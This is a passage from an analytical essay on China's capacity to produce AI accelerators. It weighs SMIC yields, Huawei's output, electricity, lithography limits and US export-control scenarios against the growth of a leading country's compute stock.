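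SMIC's yield, the share of its dies that work, is another large uncertainty. SemiAnalysis assumed lower yields than at TSMC, Intel or Samsung and thinks SMIC will very likely do better than that. But if 40% of the dies worked now, even a perfect process would raise output only 2.5-fold, which is about nine months of growth at the world's recent rate.

Forecasts of market share can make the outlook seem better than it is. The Tom's Hardware headline *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives analysts' expectations about where China's chips will come from, but little indication of how many it will have. If China stopped importing chips, domestic makers would supply 100% of the market even if they made very few.

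### Faster design for the same factories

There is little public evidence on whether AI has sped up Chinese chip design. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei split its planned Ascend 960 into two chips and moved the training version forward by nine months. The earlier date doesn't show whether AI tools, more engineers or the decision to split the chip saved the time. Huawei also announced a design for connecting a million processors. These are a vendor's plans, and some of the numbers still lack a datasheet.

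At the same event, Huawei admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so using AI to design chips faster would do little for it now. AI would help more by finding designs that need less memory or get more computing out of each die. There is a lot to gain, since the Hudson Institute says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. But better designs can't close the part of that gap that comes from manufacturing.

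### Electricity and lithography

China's greatest advantage is electricity. It generated about 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. At the efficiency of the Anthropic and Amazon data centre mentioned earlier, China's stock of chips at the end of 2025 would need about 3 gigawatts, or about 0.25% of that supply. Even a stock ten times as large, made of chips that used three times as much electricity for the same work, would need only about 8%. China could therefore power large numbers of inefficient chips if it had them.

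Lithography makes advanced chips hard to produce. A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and export controls keep them out of China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses older machines, which need several passes to print the finest layers. Each pass takes machine time and adds a chance of defects, so SMIC needs more equipment to produce the same number of working chips than it would with extreme-ultraviolet machines.

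This also limits how far China could benefit from Forethought's production loop. Robots could put up a factory building quickly, but the loop would work within China only if Chinese companies could also supply the factory's machines. Until then, every expansion would depend on equipment that China had already imported or could still buy. AI might help engineers develop better lithography machines, but building and testing them would still be slow.

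Electricity could matter more to the race if the United States ran short of it. Cunningham and colleagues mention power and capital among the possible limits on future compute growth, and Rhodium Group describes a growing American backlash against data centres. If such problems slowed the United States, China would have more time to expand its chip production.

### Holding a tenfold gap

Suppose a country starts with 1.9 million H100-equivalents, as China had at the end of 2025, and the leader has ten times as many. If the leader's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the country's must grow at the same rate to keep the gap at tenfold. The table gives the numbers in millions of H100-equivalents and assumes that no chips wear out.

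| Year | Leader's stock | Stock the country needs | Chips it must add that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 19 | 1.9 | – |
| 1 | 63 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 207 | 21 | 14 |
| 3 | 683 | 68 | 48 |

Huawei's expected output in 2026 is 150,000 to 400,000, so the first year would require 11 to 29 times as much. Hart expects Huawei to have about 60% of the Chinese market by the end of the year, so other Chinese makers could add at most about two thirds to its output, which would narrow the shortfall only a little. With enough memory, SemiAnalysis's 20 million dies would cover the first year but less than half of the second.

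Starting from such a low base, the country would fall further behind even if its production grew as fast as the leader's. If domestic production started at 400,000 and rose 3.3-fold every year, with no imports, the gap would widen to about 86-fold after three years and eventually settle near 110-fold. To get back to a tenfold gap by the end of the third year, production would have to grow more than twelvefold in each of the two years after the first. Over five years, sixfold annual growth would almost be enough.

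The task is much easier if the leader slows down. If the leader's stock grew by only 50% a year, the country would need to add 950,000 chips in the first year, a little over twice the highest estimate for Huawei.

Imports would add more compute than Chinese factories can soon produce. CFR calculates that if the US had exported 3 million H200s in 2026, China would have gained more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Beijing's reluctance to approve the H200 therefore means giving up a lot of compute. Tao (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites Chinese analysts who think tighter US controls would limit access to advanced computing power but could speed up the move to domestic chips.

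Domestic chip production makes more difference under strict US controls, because Chinese firms have fewer alternatives. Rhodium Group projects that under such controls, the gap would grow from twelvefold in 2027 to 17-fold by 2030 if China's expansion of chip production is weak, or shrink to fivefold if it goes well. If the US instead lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, the gap would peak at sevenfold in 2027 and then fall to fivefold or threefold, depending on domestic production.

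If American compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the strict scenario would require Chinese firms' compute to grow about 3.3-fold a year in the good case and 2.2-fold in the weak one. Huawei's 2026 output is far too small for such growth, so even the weak case probably requires a large increase in production. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. Rhodium's good case fits that view, though China would still be well behind in 2030.

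A country can benefit from making chips without closing the gap. Huawei's 2026 output adds 8% to 21% to China's stock of compute. If compute has two thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, that would raise China's research effort by 5% to 14% in a year, before counting any gains from automation. By the same calculation, a leader whose compute grows 3.3-fold a year would multiply its research effort by about 2.2 in a year.
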